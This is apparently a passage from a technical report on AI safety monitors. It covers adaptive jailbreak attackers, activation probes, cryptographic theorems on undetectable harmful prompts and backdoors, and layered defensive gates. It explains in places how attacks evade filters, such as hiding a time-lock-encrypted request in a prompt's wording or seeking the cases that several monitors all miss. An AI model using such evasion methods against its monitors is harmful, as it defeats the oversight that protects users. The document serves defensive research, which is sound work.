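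The attacker's strength can matter as much as whether the attacker adapts. Alfano and colleagues compared two automated attackers on the same 100 harmful objectives, with Beam's defences held fixed. With up to 256 queries per objective, the older method, PAIR, achieved 54 objectives and their own system achieved 84. Their system reached 50 objectives after 30 queries per objective, whereas PAIR needed 131. A success rate is hard to interpret unless the tester reports the attacker's budget, feedback and access. Ray similarly asks anyone who publishes a calibrated guarantee to state the calibration population and the assumed adversarial margin.

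Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, considers defences that compare the activations at one layer with a reference region for harmless requests. Such a defence cannot stop an attack whose activations lie inside that region. This is true almost by definition, and the box monitors had the same weakness. The practical risk depends on how often an attacker can reach the region while the model still does harm. Mitra's experiments, which included attacks adjusted to a probe, cannot be used to estimate this, because Mitra reported in November 2026 that errors in the evaluation code had left the empirical results unsupported.

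Replays are even less suitable for circuit breakers. A probe can score a recorded conversation, but a circuit breaker changes what the model writes, so the model may never give the recorded reply again. The tester has to attack the modified model and keep searching for requests that still produce harmful replies.

### Intractability theorems for filters

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that, under cryptographic assumptions, some models have harmful prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones. Under those assumptions, better training cannot remove every weakness of a monitor that reads only text.

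Their main theorem relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. The classic puzzle, by Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, asks for

r^(2ᵗ) mod n, with n = pq,

where p and q are large secret primes and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Someone who knows only n has to start with r and square it t times in a row, and extra computers do not help. The person who created the puzzle knows p and q, and can first replace the exponent 2ᵗ by its remainder modulo (p − 1)(q − 1).

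For example, let p = 3, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10. Squaring 2 ten times modulo 33 gives 16. The shortcut gives the same result, because 2¹⁰ = 1024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 20, and 2⁴ = 16. With realistic primes and t equal to a billion, the shortcut takes a few thousand multiplications instead of a billion.

In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request with such a puzzle and hides the result in the many arbitrary wording choices of an ordinary prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and act on the request. The filter has too little time to solve it, and without the solution the prompt looks like any other. Ball and colleagues also prove versions for stronger filters.

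| What the filter reads | How long it may run | Who cooperates with the attacker | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| prompts | much less time than the model | nobody | time-lock puzzles |
| prompts | any polynomial time | a model that shares a secret key | one-way functions |
| prompts | any polynomial time | a model with a public key | public-key encryption |
| prompts and replies | any polynomial time, even longer than the model | the model itself | time-lock puzzles |

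A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. The theorem in the last row also assumes that harm can be hard to recognise in the reply itself, as it might be in a complicated business plan.

These results establish only that vulnerable models exist, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their constructed models behave in contrived ways. The results also apply only if the filter lets most harmless prompts through, since one that blocks everything is trivially safe, and if harmless prompts are varied enough to hide a message in. The prompt theorems therefore don't cover an assistant that accepts only a dozen fixed commands.

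The theorems also do not cover monitors that read activations, because they concern filters that receive prompts or replies and have no access to the model's internals during use. In the main construction, the model solves the puzzle and then processes the harmful request in its original form. A probe that reads the activations at that point does not need to solve the puzzle, because the model has already solved it. The probe in the earlier example of mismatched invoice amounts had the same advantage.

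An activation probe can fail even if an impossibility theorem does not apply to it. The decoded request must appear in the activations in a form that the probe can read, and another model might represent it differently. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model's architecture and weights are not enough for safety. This supports monitoring the model's internals but does not show that any particular probe works.

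Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) looked for a similar limit experimentally in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*. As they gave several kinds of filter more computation, the rate of harmful outputs fell and then levelled off above zero. They identified harmful outputs largely by keywords, and even their "white-box" filter used the length and confidence of replies instead of activations, so the result is only loosely related to the theorems and does not apply to probes.

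Inspecting a model's weights may not reveal a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious trainer can give certain random-feature models a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the weights can detect. The proof does not cover language models.

### Whether the assumptions still hold

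In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that had supported many results about which problems are hard. It stated that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true, takes time exponential in the number of variables n. The new algorithm takes time of about

2 to the power O(n log log n / √log n),

as *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, explains. The exponent grows more slowly than n, but only slightly. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant set to 1, it equals n when n is 65,536, so the formula gives no saving at that size.

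Ball and colleagues do not assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and its failure does not contradict their assumptions. One-way functions need problems that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve, and the new algorithm is far from polynomial. It also does not improve on existing algorithms for many other problems, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. A proof that P = NP would rule out one-way functions, but *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the same blog, confirms that the question was still open on December 3.

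The time-lock puzzle depends on the more specific assumption that n is hard to factor. Anyone who can factor n can use the shortcut, so an efficient factoring algorithm, which large quantum computers could run, would break the puzzle. For ordinary computers, Recht (2026), in *Your Bank Account Remains Secure*, dismissed as rumours the reports in late November that RSA encryption, which also relies on factoring, had been broken.

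Two days later, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption (Shao, 2026, *Days after Anthropic's cryptography breakthrough*). Unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the warning, according to Zvi (2026, *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*). Outsiders cannot yet check whether those findings affect the puzzle.

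Cryptographers have also built time-lock puzzles from lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack on some lattice problems with extra algebraic structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group notes in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that Anthropic found no better attacks for ordinary computers and that other findings strengthen the case for lattices without such structure. Smart (2026) applies the new 3-SAT technique to structured lattices in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, but the draft depends on further assumptions, and Smart does not claim a practical attack.

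As of early December 2026, no published result overturns the assumptions behind the filter theorems, although large quantum computers would break the repeated-squaring time-lock puzzle. If an assumption failed, the theorem that depends on it would lose its support, but that would not make any existing filter reliable, because the attacks that work in practice do not need time-lock puzzles.

### What defenders can do

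The most direct way to address Ray's bound is to prove that η is small. For a last-layer probe, the developer could try to prove that every permitted change leaves the score above the threshold, as Kezins and colleagues attempted with boxes. The hard part is deciding which changes to permit. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a defence that adds random noise to inputs. The defence works only if the defender knows how far an attacker can move an input, and an attacker who knows the amount of noise can prepare for it.

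Using several monitors can also help, but how much depends on how often they miss the same violations. Suppose a gate blocks an action if either of two monitors flags it, and the monitors miss 5% and 10% of violations. If their errors are independent, the gate misses 0.5%. Without independence, it could miss anywhere from 0% to 5%, by Ray's bounds. Adding a monitor can also raise the false-alarm rate. If each monitor flags 5% of harmless actions, the gate blocks between 5% and 10% of them.

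An adaptive attacker looks for cases that both monitors miss. If an attack raises the two miss rates to 60% and 70%, between 30% and 60% of violations get past both. The minimum is 30% because the two rates add up to 130%. A probe and a text classifier are a sensible pair, since Cunningham and colleagues found that their scores agreed less closely than those of two text classifiers. But they measured this on recorded attacks, and someone attacking the pair might find the cases where both fail.

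Developers can retrain a monitor on the attacks it missed. About a third of the conversations in Iris's training data already come from a synthetic campaign of automated attacks. Retraining closes known gaps, and the developer can then recalibrate on fresh examples. The new guarantee covers only attacks like those examples, so the attacker can adapt to the retrained monitor. A test is therefore most informative when the attacker can adapt to the final version of the monitor. If probe scores influence the model's training, the developer also needs a separate monitor that had no part in it, because low scores from the original probe then partly result from that training.

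Rules on actions with exact predicates do not depend on scores that an attacker could manipulate. For Property B, the company could label its confidential files and have the gate block every message to an unapproved recipient once the assistant has opened a labelled file. Rewording the salary list would not help an attacker, because the gate does not check the wording. Like the ban on disclosures after reading private data, this rule blocks some harmless messages, and it does not protect confidential text that nobody labelled.

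Property E (the assistant never asserts what it internally represents as false) has no exact rule of this kind, because a violation depends on the assistant's internal state. The developer can enforce a narrower requirement for particular facts. For example, the software could fill in the payment status from the bank's record and prevent the assistant from writing that line. An attacker could then change the status line only by changing the record or the software. A monitor that reads activations would still have to catch any other false statement, and users, training or the model itself might raise the monitor's miss rate.
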